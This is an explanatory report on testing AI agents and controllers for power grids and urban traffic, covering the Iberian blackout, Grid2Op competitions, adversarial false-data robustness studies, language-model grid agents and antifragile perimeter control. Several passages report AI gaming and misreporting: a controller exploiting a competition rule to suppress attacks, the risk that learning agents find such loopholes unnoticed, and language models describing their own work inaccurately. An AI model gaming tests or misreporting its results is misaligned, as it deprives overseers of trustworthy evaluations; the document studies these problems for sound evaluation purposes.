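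Some indicators looked good before the blackout but did not reveal the danger. Red Eléctrica says that the grid's inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning machines to resist changes in frequency, was above the level ENTSO-E recommends. In the panel's simulations, even more inertia would not have kept the peninsula in step with Europe. Europe's official incident scale did not register the danger either. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a legal blog's copy of part of the final report, explains that the scale counts high voltage as a violation only after it has been above the threshold for more than 30 seconds. In Spain, the voltage was above the threshold for 16 seconds before the system collapsed. The oscillations also stayed within the scale's limits.

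Past events provide some information about future ones. Power Magazine notes that the blackout's causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe, so the failure was less surprising than the phrase "first of its kind" suggests. For more ordinary outages, *Data-driven quantification and visualization of resilience metrics of power distribution system* (2025) relates total restoration time to the number of outages in each weather event, which earlier models often ignored. A utility could use this relationship to estimate repair time after a storm somewhat like earlier ones, but it would be of little help with a new kind of collapse.

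The main reply to the objection is stress testing, in which engineers simulate a failure instead of waiting for one. Albustami and Taha built a stress test for high-voltage cascades. It starts from the current state of the grid and considers each possible next event, such as a plant disconnecting, a sudden cut in output or an operator switching a line. For each event, it calculates the voltage that every protective relay would measure in the short time it takes to act. It then predicts which relays would disconnect their plants, and which others would follow. If a cascade looks likely, the test searches for the cheapest fast change in reactive power that would prevent it.

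They tested the method on four standard test grids and on a simulated grid with 2,000 connection points, where they reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout. The method flagged every event that led to a further disconnection within the relays' reaction time, and it never classified a plant as safe if the plant then disconnected within that time. Where data on a relay were too poor for a conclusion, it flagged the problem instead of assuming the plant was safe. Researchers also use simulated grids to test AI agents, and they measure the agent's performance separately.

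This partly answers the objection. The test could have examined events that had never occurred in Spain, whereas the ordinary checks it would supplement look mainly at steady conditions after a single failure. But Albustami and Taha designed it after the blackout, when everyone knew what to look for. The test leaves out overloaded lines and failures that involve only frequency, so a grid could pass and still collapse for one of those reasons. It also needs accurate relay settings. On 28 April many settings differed from the rules, and grid operators could barely monitor the small rooftop solar systems that were disconnecting.

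Recovery is easier to test than collapse because many different disasters end with a dead grid, and operators can practise restarting it without knowing what will cause the next blackout. The panel recommends realistic tests every three years of the plants that are supposed to start without outside power, along with joint exercises for the companies that have to work together. It also recommends that grid operators and key power plants have at least 24 hours of communications that don't depend on public networks, because voice links failed at some distribution companies and power plants during the restoration.

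## Testing AI agents that manage a power grid

Researchers mostly test AI agents for power grids on congestion, in which a line or transformer nears or exceeds the load it can safely carry. If an overload lasts, protective equipment disconnects the line, which can start a cascading failure. Congestion is a more routine problem than the high voltage that began the Iberian collapse.

Suppose two 50 MW generators at one substation send 100 MW to a city over a short line and a long one. The power divides according to the lines' electrical properties, regardless of how much each line can carry. Here 70 MW takes the short line, which has a limit of 60 MW, and 30 MW takes the long line, which has a limit of 55 MW. To relieve the short line, the operator can turn the generators down to a combined output of about 86 MW and pay a plant in the city to supply the other 14 MW. Engineers call this redispatch.

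Changing the connections is cheaper because it avoids the cost of replacement power. Many substations have two busbars, the conductors that lines and generators attach to. If the operator separates them and puts one generator and one line on each, each line carries 50 MW. But a fault on either line then cuts off a generator, whereas with joined busbars both generators could have shared the remaining line at reduced output.

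Grid operators make little use of such switching, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), because the right configuration is hard to find. A substation with ten connections and two busbars has 512 possible arrangements, and ten such substations together have more than 10^27. No operator can search through that many while a line is overheating, so the problem has attracted AI researchers.

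### Grid2Op and the competitions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that raise a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) points out that an agent can't learn this way on a real grid, so it needs a simulated one. RTE, the French transmission grid operator, started the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions to encourage work on such agents. They use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator.

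In the runs described in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), each step represents five minutes. The agent receives the flow on every line, the production and consumption at every point, and details of any disconnected lines. It can switch connections, change the output of power plants or do nothing, and it can simulate an action before taking it. Grid2Op checks the action against its rules, which include a limit on how often the agent may operate the same equipment, and then calculates the new flows. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically. The run ends as soon as any substation fails to supply its customers.

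This last rule limits what the simulator can show about resilience. Because a run stops when the first customers lose power, it can only test whether an agent recovers from problems that don't interrupt supply. It can't test whether an agent can cut off one district to save the rest, as a real operator may do, or restore supply after a blackout, as Spain's operators spent a night doing.

The 2019 competition used a small grid with 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The grid had 20 lines and 5 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). The organisers concluded in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) that agents could control the grid's connections in real time but still fell well short of the best possible performance. In 2020 the competition used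 a larger grid with 59 lines and 22 generators.

Marot and colleagues describe the robustness track of the second 2020 competition. A simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times, and agents had to keep everyone supplied for a week. An agent that did nothing scored 0 and one that completed every scenario scored 80, with up to 20 more for cutting costs. The organisers' own rule-based system scored about 25. The winner, from the Chinese company Baidu, scored 59.26, still well short of completing every week. Marot and colleagues also found that agents became more robust when they had trained against an opponent.

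### Giving the agent false data

The opponent in that competition damaged the grid but left the agent's information accurate. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), Timothy Tjhay, Ricardo Bessa and Jose Paulos instead changed only the data that the agent received. Grid2Op still calculated the flows from the true state of the grid, so any loss of performance came from the agent's own decisions. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI to be robust but gives no detailed method for measuring robustness, and the paper proposes one.

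Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos ran a pre-trained agent on a 14-bus grid for 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks at five minutes a step. They compared how it performed on accurate data and on data altered by several kinds of perturbation. Some perturbations were random, like the errors that a faulty sensor or a bad connection might cause. Others were generated by an adversary, a second program trained to find the changes that harmed the agent most.

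They used four measures of robustness and three of resilience.

| Metric | Property | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reward | Robustness | How much less reward the agent collects than in a normal run |
| Changed actions | Robustness | How often the false data lead the agent to a different action |
| Steps survived | Robustness | How long the run lasts before supply fails |
| Reward per action | Robustness | The reward collected relative to the number of actions |
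| Degradation time | Resilience | How long the reward keeps falling after a disturbance |
| Recovery time | Resilience | How long the reward takes to return to its normal level |
| Area between reward curves | Resilience | The total gap between normal and disturbed reward over time |

Suppose an agent normally earns a reward of 100 at every step. False data cause it to make a poor switching decision, and the reward falls steadily to 60 over four steps (the degradation time), then climbs steadily back to 100 over six (the recovery time). The area between the normal and actual reward curves is a triangle ten steps wide and 40 high, which has an area of 200.

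The area is calculated like the loss formula for a blackout, but with the agent's reward in place of the electricity that customers receive. The two can differ a great deal because designers choose the reward, which might depend on spare capacity in the lines or on operating cost. An agent could lose a fifth of its reward while every customer has full power, or lose very little until the step at which the grid fails.

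### Stability and reachability

Two of these ideas have counterparts in ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on the robustness of neural networks (ISO, 2023). The standard defines stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change, and the count of changed actions measures this. Reachability describes whether an agent can get into a given set of states in a given environment. Survival time is a measure of reachability if those are the states in which customers lose power, and recovery time is one if they are the states in which the grid is back to normal.

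The standard requires more than a simulation can provide. A stability criterion must hold for every input in a stated domain, and the standard's methods are mathematical proofs that no input in that domain violates the criterion. The 35 episodes are only examples from the domain. Even if an agent completed all 35 without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 8% per episode at the 95% confidence level. An adversary's failure to find a harmful input also doesn't prove that none exists.

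An agent that changes its action in response to false data isn't necessarily making a mistake. Several switching actions may relieve the same line equally well, so the agent could change its choice often without performing worse. If the false data show an overload, an agent that responds to it is doing what its designers wanted. Counting changed actions is most useful alongside measuring lost reward. Many changes with little loss suggest that the alternatives were harmless, while a few changes with a large loss suggest that the agent is vulnerable at particular moments.

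### Random faults and a trained adversary

The agent survived for about 95% of its normal time under random faults with a probability of 20%, but for less than 30% under the trained adversary. If its normal runs lasted the full four weeks, it would have survived about 26.6 days with random faults and less than 8.4 days with the adversary.

The gap is the most useful result in the paper. A utility that tested only with random faults would conclude that its agent hardly needed good data, because random errors mostly occur when the grid has spare capacity or affect readings that don't change the decision. An adversary can target the few moments and readings that matter. The 95% figure is therefore some evidence of how the agent copes with failing sensors, but very little evidence of how it would cope with sabotage.

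The study's result for the adversary may overstate the danger in a real control room. Grid operators usually cross-check measurements against each other before other software uses them, which would catch some false readings. An intruder would also need access to the agent's data and a way to learn how the agent responds. However, the adversary in the study did not attack the equipment, and a real attacker might attack both the data and the equipment.

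Survival relative to normal can make a poor agent look robust. An agent that always does nothing scores 100%, however soon the grid fails, because false data can't change its actions and it survives as long as it would with accurate data. This matters in practice because reinforcement learning agents for switching often settle on doing nothing, as *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* notes. They do so because the usual arrangement of connections is mostly satisfactory and better ones are rare. Tests therefore also need an absolute score, such as the number of weeks completed.

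### Do short runs flatter the recovery figures?

The trained adversary was the most dangerous opponent, ending runs much sooner than the random faults did. It also produced the fewest degradations per 1,000 steps, so that rate alone would wrongly suggest that the agent coped best with it.

Dividing the number of degradations by the number of steps adjusts for short runs having less time for anything to go wrong, but not for how each degradation ends. In a hypothetical run with random faults, the agent might last 7,600 steps and recover from all 38 dips in reward. With a trained adversary, it might last 2,000 steps and have four dips, the last of which ends in a blackout. The rates are 5 and 2 per 1,000 steps, so the second run looks better even though it ended in failure.

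Recovery time has the same problem. The fatal dip has no recovery time, so an average over completed recoveries includes only the other three dips. Similarly, a hospital that averaged recovery time only over patients who went home would look better if more of its severely ill patients died. When patients die or leave a study before they recover, medical researchers call the observations censored and use methods that keep them in the calculation.

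The area between the curves can mislead in the same way if it covers only the steps before the run ends. In the example, four dips of 200 each add up to 800. But the agent also lost 100 points at each of the 6,064 steps the blackout prevented, or 606,400 in all. Counting those steps as zero reward would reverse the comparison.

Early endings therefore probably make the recovery figures look better than they should, though it is unclear by how much. The adversary may also have caused fewer degradations because it attacked rarely and at well-chosen moments, or because it kept the agent in one long decline that counts as a single degradation. Neither would be a sign of resilience. Researchers could resolve this by reporting what share of degradations ended in a blackout and by measuring the area over all 8,064 steps.

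### How far the result carries

The study tested one agent on one small grid with 14 buses. A single bad switching decision can affect a large part of a grid that size, so a bigger grid might give the agent more chances to recover. It would also give an adversary many more readings to alter, so a bigger grid could either help or hurt the agent. A different agent might fail on different data, and one trained against false data might well do better, by analogy with the earlier finding on agents trained against line disconnections.

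Nobody has set a pass mark for these tests, and it isn't clear whether a 95% survival rate under random faults is good enough for a national grid when the other 5% are blackouts. ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft companion standard on statistical testing (ISO, 2025), requires testers to choose and justify a threshold before the test but doesn't give a number. It also warns that sampling can miss some sequences that lead to a dangerous state, especially when the environment is unpredictable. The draft restricts statistical tests of reachability to systems with a small enough range of outputs, a condition that is hard to meet for an agent with tens of thousands of switching actions. A European standard on accuracy and robustness was still in development when AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, wrote its guide on the subject.

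Air traffic control offers a way to set a pass mark for AI agents using an existing standard for human trainees. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) assesses agents with the simulator exercises that British trainee controllers have to pass. A regulator has certified the curriculum, and expert instructors help judge the agents. Grid operators also train on simulators, so a similar test for grid agents seems feasible. It would need extra exercises for failures that human trainees rarely show, such as responding confidently to data that a person would recognise as absurd.

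### From power to rail and air traffic

*AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, from the EU's research results database CORDIS, lists the false-data study among the publications of AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project. AI4REALNET covers power grids, railways and air traffic, has a budget of about €4 million and runs from October 2023 to March 2027. Its partners include RTE and TenneT, another transmission grid operator.

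CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* says that by September 2025 the project had extended the approach to all three sectors, using Grid2Op for power, Flatland for trains and BlueSky for aircraft. Perturbation agents simulate cyberattacks and failures in each sector. The evaluation plan has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. It covers resilience, in the form of recovery after a perturbation, and the people who work with the agents, including their workload and their trust in the software.

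A common set of indicators lets researchers compare methods across sectors, but the raw numbers would be hard to compare. A train can usually stop and wait while a dispatcher resolves a conflict, but an aircraft can't, and a power grid has to stay balanced every second. A ten-minute recovery could therefore be a minor delay in one sector and a disaster in another.

Rail researchers have also tried to make the agents themselves more robust. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) splits the rescheduling of trains in Flatland between two levels of agents, one deciding when trains depart and the other choosing their routes. It reports that the split improves performance and robustness as traffic gets denser. Power researchers are also looking at divided control. The competitions had mostly put a single agent in charge of everything, so *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues,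 2026) offers a test for several agents that share control of a grid.

AI4REALNET is also working on software that predicts when an agent is about to fail. *AINETUS*, a set of slides from February (Bessa, 2026), lists this software among the project's open-source tools and gives April 2026 as the planned date for integrating the components at RTE. The slides present the agents as assistants whose suggestions operators can adopt, with people remaining accountable. Such a warning could matter more than a small gain in robustness, because an operator who knows ten minutes ahead that the agent is likely to fail has time to take over. Testing the software requires different measures, such as how many failures it catches, how early it catches them, and how many false alarms it raises.

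### The 2026 competition

The project's 2026 competition used a much larger grid, with 118 buses, 186 lines and 62 generators. Each scenario lasted a week, and an opponent disconnected lines in three regions without warning. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one entry, a controller that completed 189 of the 208 final test scenarios and ranked among the top five in an earlier phase.

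The controller has no learned decision rule, so it is conventional automation and not an AI agent. When it expects congestion, it draws up a list of possible switching and generation changes. To narrow down the list, it uses quick approximations of how power would move. For example, the flow on line ℓ after line e opens is roughly

f_ℓ + L_ℓe × f_e,

where f_ℓ and f_e are the present flows and L_ℓe is the share of line e's power that would move to line ℓ. If line e carries 40 MW and the share is 0.5, line ℓ gains 20 MW. The controller then simulates the best candidates ten minutes ahead with a full power-flow calculation and chooses the one with the lowest combined cost in overloads, wasted renewable energy and redispatch. It made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds.

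Krame Kadurha and colleagues also tried adding three learned components. One that suggested extra actions brought no detectable improvement. Another that ranked the candidate actions at best equalled the hand-written ranking, and a third that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. The team limits this finding to the models it tried. Still, a utility considering a learned agent for congestion should first check whether the agent beats a good conventional controller.

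Part of the controller's success came from a quirk in the competition. The opponent could not start an attack in a region if any of the lines it could target there was already out of service, so the controller deliberately kept one of those lines disconnected in each region. The team measured the effect on 764 practice scenarios.

| Controller | Scenarios completed, of 764 | Attacks that took place |
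|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 | 62 |
| Without deliberately opening lines | 679 | 2,378 |
| Doing nothing | 152 | 1,226 |
| Only reconnecting lines | 92 | 3,513 |

The controller completed 89% of scenarios without the trick and 92% with it, so most of its performance did not depend on the trick. But with the trick, nearly all the attacks disappeared, and anyone who saw only the final score would have taken it as evidence that the controller could withstand them. In the bottom two rows, putting a disconnected line back into service did worse than doing nothing, although this is normally sensible, partly because it exposed the region to attack again.

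A real attacker would not follow such a rule and could take advantage of the missing lines. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge this and propose opponents that adapt their timing and targets. A learning agent could find the same loophole during training unnoticed, because the only visible sign would be a higher score. Testers can guard against this by changing the opponent's rules between training and the final test.

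### Language models as grid operators

Most of the agents in these competitions were specialised programs that take in measurements and produce switching commands. Since 2025 researchers have also given grid tasks to language models, which read a description of the problem, call a power-flow simulator and propose actions in text. *Grid-Agent* (2025) introduced one such system for finding and correcting grid violations, and described it as an exploration.

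*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes one such agent, GridDebugAgent, which is built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Given a grid with a fault, such as an overloaded line, the agent tries a remedy, runs the simulator, reads the result and tries again, up to 50 times. In one example, it disconnected a line, found that the voltage was too high at two buses and reduced the generator settings. This trial-and-error approach suits engineers planning for next week better than a control room in an emergency, though the simulator does show any harmful side effects of each attempt.

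*FLARE* (2026) tested five fairly small models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, on restoring power to a local distribution network from incomplete or degraded data. A separate guard checked each proposal against the physics of the network before it took effect. The guard rejected 15,706 proposals, of which 15,142 would have been unsafe and 8,165 involved overloading equipment. No unsafe action got through, but the models would have been dangerous without the guard.

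*FLARE* also measured regret, meaning how far a result falls short of the best one available. Giving the models the true state of the network changed their average regret by less than 0.05 in every case. Poor data were evidently not the main reason for their mistakes, whereas the reinforcement learning agent failed quickly when an adversary chose its data. Changes to the software around the model sometimes had a much larger effect. Removing its memory of earlier steps raised the average regret of the smallest model by 0.51 but hardly affected the others. A test result for a language-model agent therefore applies to the combination of model, tools and instructions, and a utility that changes any of these would need to test again.

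In some of their worst runs in *FLARE*, the models did almost nothing. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (2026) also found inaction when language models managed simulated household devices before, during and after a power cut. One model received a warning of the coming outage and concluded that nothing was wrong. Another treated the alert as a software bug and set out to report it. A third proposed switching off the fridge as a non-essential load. The test covered homes rather than a transmission grid, but it showed a different kind of error from the false-data study, since the models had correct information and misunderstood their job.

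Language models can also describe their own work inaccurately, which makes grading harder. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by hiding the evaluator from the agent. The agent searches a 39-bus grid for pairs of failures that would overload the remaining lines, then submits a report with its evidence. The evaluator recalculates the physics independently and gives no credit for a convincing explanation if the numbers are wrong.

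Nearly all these tests are limited because they calculate a series of steady states and leave out the seconds in between. In the Iberian blackout, the Spanish grid collapsed 84 seconds after its voltage began to rise, so the entire event would fit inside one five-minute step of Grid2Op. *AgentiGrid* (2026) reviewed earlier language-model agents for power systems and found that, apart from one that ranked failures by severity, none checked its results against stability criteria. A power grid is stable if its voltage, frequency and generator rotation stay under control after a shock. *AgentiGrid* introduces an agent that simulates the seconds between steady states, but it is a tool for engineers' studies and doesn't control a grid in real time.

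## Traffic control designed to gain from disruption

Robustness and resilience both mean limiting the loss from a shock. In his 2012 book *Antifragile*, the essayist and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb argued that some things benefit from volatility, which he called antifragile. Traffic engineers have since tried to build this property into a reinforcement learning agent that limits how many cars enter a city centre by setting the traffic lights at the centre's boundary. The agent acts without human approval, but it has so far run only in simulations.

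### What makes something fragile

Taleb and Douady (2012) express the idea mathematically in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*. Their examples include a coffee cup that survives thousands of small knocks but would shatter under a single knock with their combined force. Harm to the cup grows faster than the size of the knock. Taleb and Douady argue that anything still intact must respond this way, because small shocks are so much more common than large ones. For example, the Earth has close to 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day, which do no damage.

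A system that is harmed more by an increase in the size of a shock than it is helped by an equal decrease suffers when shocks become more variable, even if their average size stays the same. Suppose 10% more cars than usual add 10 minutes to a commute, while 10% fewer cars save only 4. If traffic alternates daily between the two, the commute takes an average of 3 minutes longer than it would in steady traffic.

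Taleb and Douady's measure of fragility looks only at bad outcomes. One of their examples is the arrival time of an aircraft. Suppose more variable weather raises the average delay from 10 minutes to 11, and the part of that average that comes from delays of over an hour rises from 1 minute to 1.6. The fragility at the one-hour threshold is then 0.6, the increase in serious delay for each extra minute of average delay. In general, it is

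∂ξ/∂s⁻,

where s⁻ is the average shortfall below a chosen reference point and ξ is the part of it that comes from outcomes worse than the threshold.

A system is antifragile if it gains from variability among good outcomes and is not fragile among bad ones, so antifragility is not quite the opposite of fragility. The buyer of a stock option is in roughly this position, because the buyer can lose at most the option's price, while a more volatile share price raises the chance of a large profit.

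Using this idea does not require knowing how likely a disaster is. *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* (2018) explains that the curvature of a response is enough to reveal fragility. In the commuting example, comparing the 10 minutes lost with the 4 minutes saved was enough to show it.

### A definition for infrastructure

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) adapts the definition to cities. Let g(s) be the expected performance of a system given a shock of size s. The system is robust wherever g is nearly flat, and resilient if performance returns to its earlier level within an acceptable time. It is antifragile to a particular kind of shock if g is convex (curves upwards) over a stated range of shock sizes. If larger shocks do more harm, convexity means that each extra unit of shock adds less harm than the one before.

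A result called Jensen's inequality links this shape to variability. For a convex g,

E[g(S)] ≥ g(E[S]),

so average performance over varied shocks is at least as good as performance under a constant shock of average size. The table compares two shocks of size 1 with a pair of sizes 0 and 2, which has the same average.

| Performance g(s) | Shape | Total for shocks of 1 and 1 | Total for shocks of 0 and 2 |
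|---|---|---|---|
| −s² | Concave | −2 | −4 |
| −√s | Convex | −2 | −1.41 |
| +√s | Concave | +2 | +1.41 |

A system with a convex response gains from variability in shocks, but doesn't necessarily gain from each shock. With the convex response −√s, every shock does harm, but the system loses less when the shocks vary. The response +√s is concave, so the system benefits from every shock but does better when the shocks are steady.

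Ghoroghi argues that convexity has to come from learning, because rationing can't produce it even when the least important uses are cut first. Suppose a city's emergency plan for a road closure gives up the least important trips first. If the first trip is worth 1, the next 2 and the one after that 3, the total loss grows from 1 to 3 to 6 as the closure gets worse. Any other order would lose more, but the loss still grows faster than the shock. If the city instead learns from a moderate disruption that some delivery firms can easily switch to nights, and makes the switch permanent, the benefit continues after the disruption ends and may eventually exceed the loss it caused. Ghoroghi gives perimeter control by a learning agent as an example.

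### How perimeter control works

Perimeter control uses the traffic lights around a busy district to limit how many vehicles enter. It relies on a curve called the macroscopic fundamental diagram, which relates the number of vehicles in a district to the flow of traffic. Nikolas Geroliminis and Carlos Daganzo demonstrated the curve in 2008 with data from road detectors in Yokohama. When a district is nearly empty, each additional car increases the number of trips completed per minute. Beyond a critical number, cars get in each other's way and fewer trips are completed, until traffic reaches gridlock at the far end of the curve.

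Suppose 6 cars a second finish their trips in a city centre when it contains 4,000 cars, but only 4 a second do when it contains 6,000. If 5 cars a second enter, a centre with 4,000 cars gradually empties, while one with 6,000 gains a car every second, which slows traffic and makes the centre fill even faster. The fuller centre can recover if the traffic lights let in only 3 cars a second.

Sun, Makridis and colleagues (2024), in *Antifragile perimeter control*, simulated a centre surrounded by an outer region. Every three minutes, the controller chooses what share of the traffic waiting to cross the boundary may do so in each direction. For vehicles in region i heading for region j, the number n changes according to

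dn_ij/dt = q_ij − u_ij × M_ij,

where q_ij is new demand, M_ij is the flow that would cross without any restriction, and u_ij is the share that the controller lets through. This share must stay between 0.1 and 0.9, because real traffic lights cannot stay red indefinitely and lose some time whenever they change.

### How disruption data enter the agent

Sun and colleagues started from an agent that Zhou and Gayah designed in 2021. It received the number of vehicles and the expected demand, and its reward was the number of completed trips. Expected demand is least reliable during a disruption, so Sun and colleagues replaced it with the number of trips that vehicles were completing. They also gave the agent the rate at which vehicle numbers were changing and whether that rate was rising or falling. These data let the agent react to a surge before the centre is full.

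The new agent's reward also has an extra term, which the paper calls redundancy. It penalises the agent if the centre passes the critical number or fills quickly when close to it. The agent therefore learns to aim slightly below the peak of the curve, which leaves some room for surprises. Another term penalises abrupt changes to the lights, using the sixth power of the change. Moving the share from 0.5 to 0.6 adds almost no penalty, while jumping from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 0.26.

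Finally, the agent keeps training after disruptions begin. Each run has 75 episodes, each simulating a three-hour peak period. The first 50 have ordinary traffic, and the last 25 have steadily larger disruptions. Sun and colleagues test the agent on each disruption before training it on that disruption, so in the basic version it always faces a larger disruption than any it has faced before. They repeat every experiment 25 times because reinforcement learning results vary from run to run.

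### Results

The comparison included Zhou and Gayah's agent (the baseline agent) and two conventional controllers. The first, model predictive control (MPC), uses a traffic model to predict the next 30 minutes and choose the best settings. The second, MPC-MHE, also estimates how much road capacity the centre has lost. Sun and colleagues simulated two kinds of disruption. In one, demand in the centre grew by up to 12,000 vehicles, about a third of normal demand. In the other, the centre lost up to 30% of its capacity, as it might after lane closures. They tested MPC-MHE only on lost capacity, because it offers no advantage over MPC when demand surges. They also ran simulations in which the size of each disruption varied randomly around the planned value.

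The main measure was the total time vehicles spent on the network. The table shows how much less time they spent under the new agent than under the baseline agent. It also shows the skewness of the results, a measure of how sharply losses grow.

| Disruption | Average time saved | Time saved at the largest disruption | Final skewness, new agent | Final skewness, baseline agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
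| Extra demand | 10.7% | 27.6% | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Extra demand, random variation | 11.9% | 22.6% | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Lost capacity | 18.5% | 41.9% | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Lost capacity, random variation | 15.3% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The paper's conclusion gives 0.46 instead of 0.54 for the new agent under lost capacity, but the higher figure appears twice in the results.

The new agent's lead over the conventional controllers was smaller than its lead over the baseline agent. At the largest demand surge, MPC saved 13.0% compared with the baseline agent, so the new agent's advantage over MPC was about 17%. At the largest loss of capacity, MPC-MHE saved 31.6%, which leaves the new agent about 15% ahead. Both leads are still substantial, and MPC-MHE depends on an accurate model of how capacity declines, which a city would struggle to obtain during a disaster.

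The baseline agent reopened the boundary too soon. It followed demand closely, so it let more cars in once the peak had passed, even though the centre was still too full. The new agent kept entry near the minimum for longer.

The redundancy term accounted for little of the time saved. At the largest loss of capacity, vehicles spent about 21,100 hours on the network under the full design and 21,800 when the researchers set the term's weights to zero. The baseline agent's total, calculated from the 41.9% saving, was about 36,300 hours. Most of the improvement must have come from the other changes, probably the better data. The redundancy term had a larger effect on the skewness of the losses, which rose from 0.54 to 0.67 without it. Making the term a hundred times stronger increased both the time spent and the skewness.

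The speed of learning mattered much more. When Sun and colleagues cut the learning rates to a quarter, vehicles spent more than twice as long on the network at the largest demand surge. Rates four times as high sometimes gave slightly better results and sometimes made training fail completely. In a real city, an agent would have to keep changing to learn from disruptions, so a safety test of one version is weak evidence that a retrained version is safe.

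### From ideal data to Zurich

These results assume that the agent knows how many vehicles are heading for each region. Cities rarely have this information, but they can use detectors to estimate the total number of vehicles in a district and count those crossing its boundary. With only such data, the new agent saved an average of 4.8% during demand surges and 8.4% during the largest one, compared with a baseline agent working under similar limits. When capacity was lost, it saved an average of 9.9%, and 25.8% for the largest loss.

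Sun and colleagues also added their changes to newer reinforcement learning algorithms and found gains of roughly 25% to 35% under demand surges, so the approach doesn't seem to depend on one algorithm. Cristian Axenie, a co-author, had earlier worked on antifragile control for mobile robots and for a model of cancer treatment.

The most realistic test used data from central Zurich, where bridges connect two halves of the city. The researchers based the traffic curves on measurements from road detectors, but they moved the starting points of some trips to the other side of the river because too few drivers crossed between the two halves for perimeter control to make much difference. The disruptions were ten occasions in 2021 when traffic set a new record, the largest 24.5% above the previous year's average. The new agent again did best, and its advantage grew as the disruptions got larger.

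Even the Zurich test models traffic as a flow between two regions, not as individual vehicles. It leaves out boundary queues long enough to block other junctions, which could be a serious problem for a controller that works by making cars wait. The study also assumes error-free sensors, so it doesn't test how the agent would cope with the kind of false data that defeated the power-grid agent. Huawei's Munich research centre provided most of the funding and employed one of the authors.

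### Smaller losses, not convexity

With an antifragile controller, time spent on the network would rise more and more slowly as disruptions grow. Sun and colleagues look for this by calculating the skewness of the 25 results from the disrupted episodes. If the disruptions increase in equal steps, skewness is 0 when time rises in a straight line, positive when it rises faster and faster, and negative when it levels off. For comparison, time that rises with the square of the disruption has a skewness of about 0.6.

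The new agent's final skewness was positive in all four tests in the table. Its losses generally grew less sharply than those under the other controllers, but they did not flatten out. The study shows smaller losses and a gentler curve, but it does not show convexity. Sun and colleagues claim only that their agent is "relatively more antifragile" than the alternatives. They say full antifragility may be unattainable, citing a mathematical proof that urban road networks are fragile by nature. With realistic data, the difference in shape nearly disappeared under demand surges, where average skewness was 0.39 for the new agent and 0.41 for the baseline.

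The tests with random variation come closer to the definition of antifragility because they make the disruptions more variable while keeping their average size about the same. An antifragile controller should do better in these tests, but the new agent did somewhat worse. The tests are imperfect because random variation also makes training harder, but they provide the study's most direct evidence, which suggests that the agent is not antifragile.

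The baseline agent appeared to benefit from random variation at the largest loss of capacity because its network was already in gridlock. A larger shock could hardly make things worse, while a smaller one sometimes avoided the gridlock. Glasses so thin that any knock breaks them would benefit in the same way, since two knocks of size 1 would break two glasses, while knocks of 0 and 2 would break only one. A convex curve is therefore a good sign only if the system also performs well in absolute terms. Skewness can also mislead, because it starts to fall once a network is gridlocked.

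The order of the disruptions makes the results harder to interpret. In the basic demand test, each surge was only about 480 vehicles larger than the last, so the agent always had recent experience of something similar. Real disruptions arrive in no particular order, so a city may face its worst flood before any small ones. The curve also mixes the effect of a larger shock with the effect of more training. A clearer experiment would expose two copies of the agent to the same average disruption, steady for one and variable for the other, and compare their total losses.

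### The limits of gaining from shocks

Ghoroghi accepts that no physical system can be convex for shocks of every size, because a large enough shock will use up any spare capacity. A claim of antifragility therefore has to state the kind of shock and the range of sizes it covers. This makes the claim testable, but a city cannot limit its shocks to that range. Sun and colleagues say that their agent is unsuitable for catastrophes that quickly bring a network to gridlock.

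Rare shocks outside the interval can cancel the gains within it. For example, a disruption of size s might cause a loss of √s up to size 4, while anything larger causes gridlock and a loss of 20.

| Mix of shocks, average size 2 | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Always 2 | 1.41 |
| Half 0, half 4 | 1.00 |
| 55% of size 0, 40% of size 4, 5% of size 8 | 1.80 |

Variability reduces the cost in the second row, but in the third, a 5% chance of gridlock outweighs that reduction. Ghoroghi separates a claim about shocks within the interval from a claim about all shocks. The broader claim holds only if the gains inside the interval exceed the expected losses outside it. Taleb and Douady's definition is stricter because it rules out fragility to the worst outcomes. The claim about all shocks is the one that matters to a city deciding whether to rely on such a controller.

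Total time on the network, like the total loss in a blackout, also doesn't show who is harmed. At the largest demand surge, the new agent restricted entry to the centre for longer than the baseline agent did, making drivers from outside wait so that traffic in the centre could keep moving. Ghoroghi proposes minimum standards of fairness that a design must meet before anyone considers its average performance. For perimeter control, a city could set a maximum wait at each entrance and then measure how much of the time saving remains.

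Planners also disagree about whether antifragility differs from resilience. Some call it "extended resilience", in which a system recovers from a shock and then performs better than before. Curci and Chiffi (2024) reject this view in *Fragility and Antifragility in Cities and Regions*. They argue that extended resilience improves what a system already does, whereas an antifragile system can develop new functions after a shock. It would also seek more exposure to uncertainty, while a resilient system would try to reduce its exposure.

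The traffic agent does not meet this test either, because it performs the same task throughout. Calling it antifragile adds little to calling it adaptive. The convexity definition is still useful because, unlike the concept of resilience, it predicts that varied shocks will do less harm than steady ones of the same average size. So far this prediction has not held for perimeter control.

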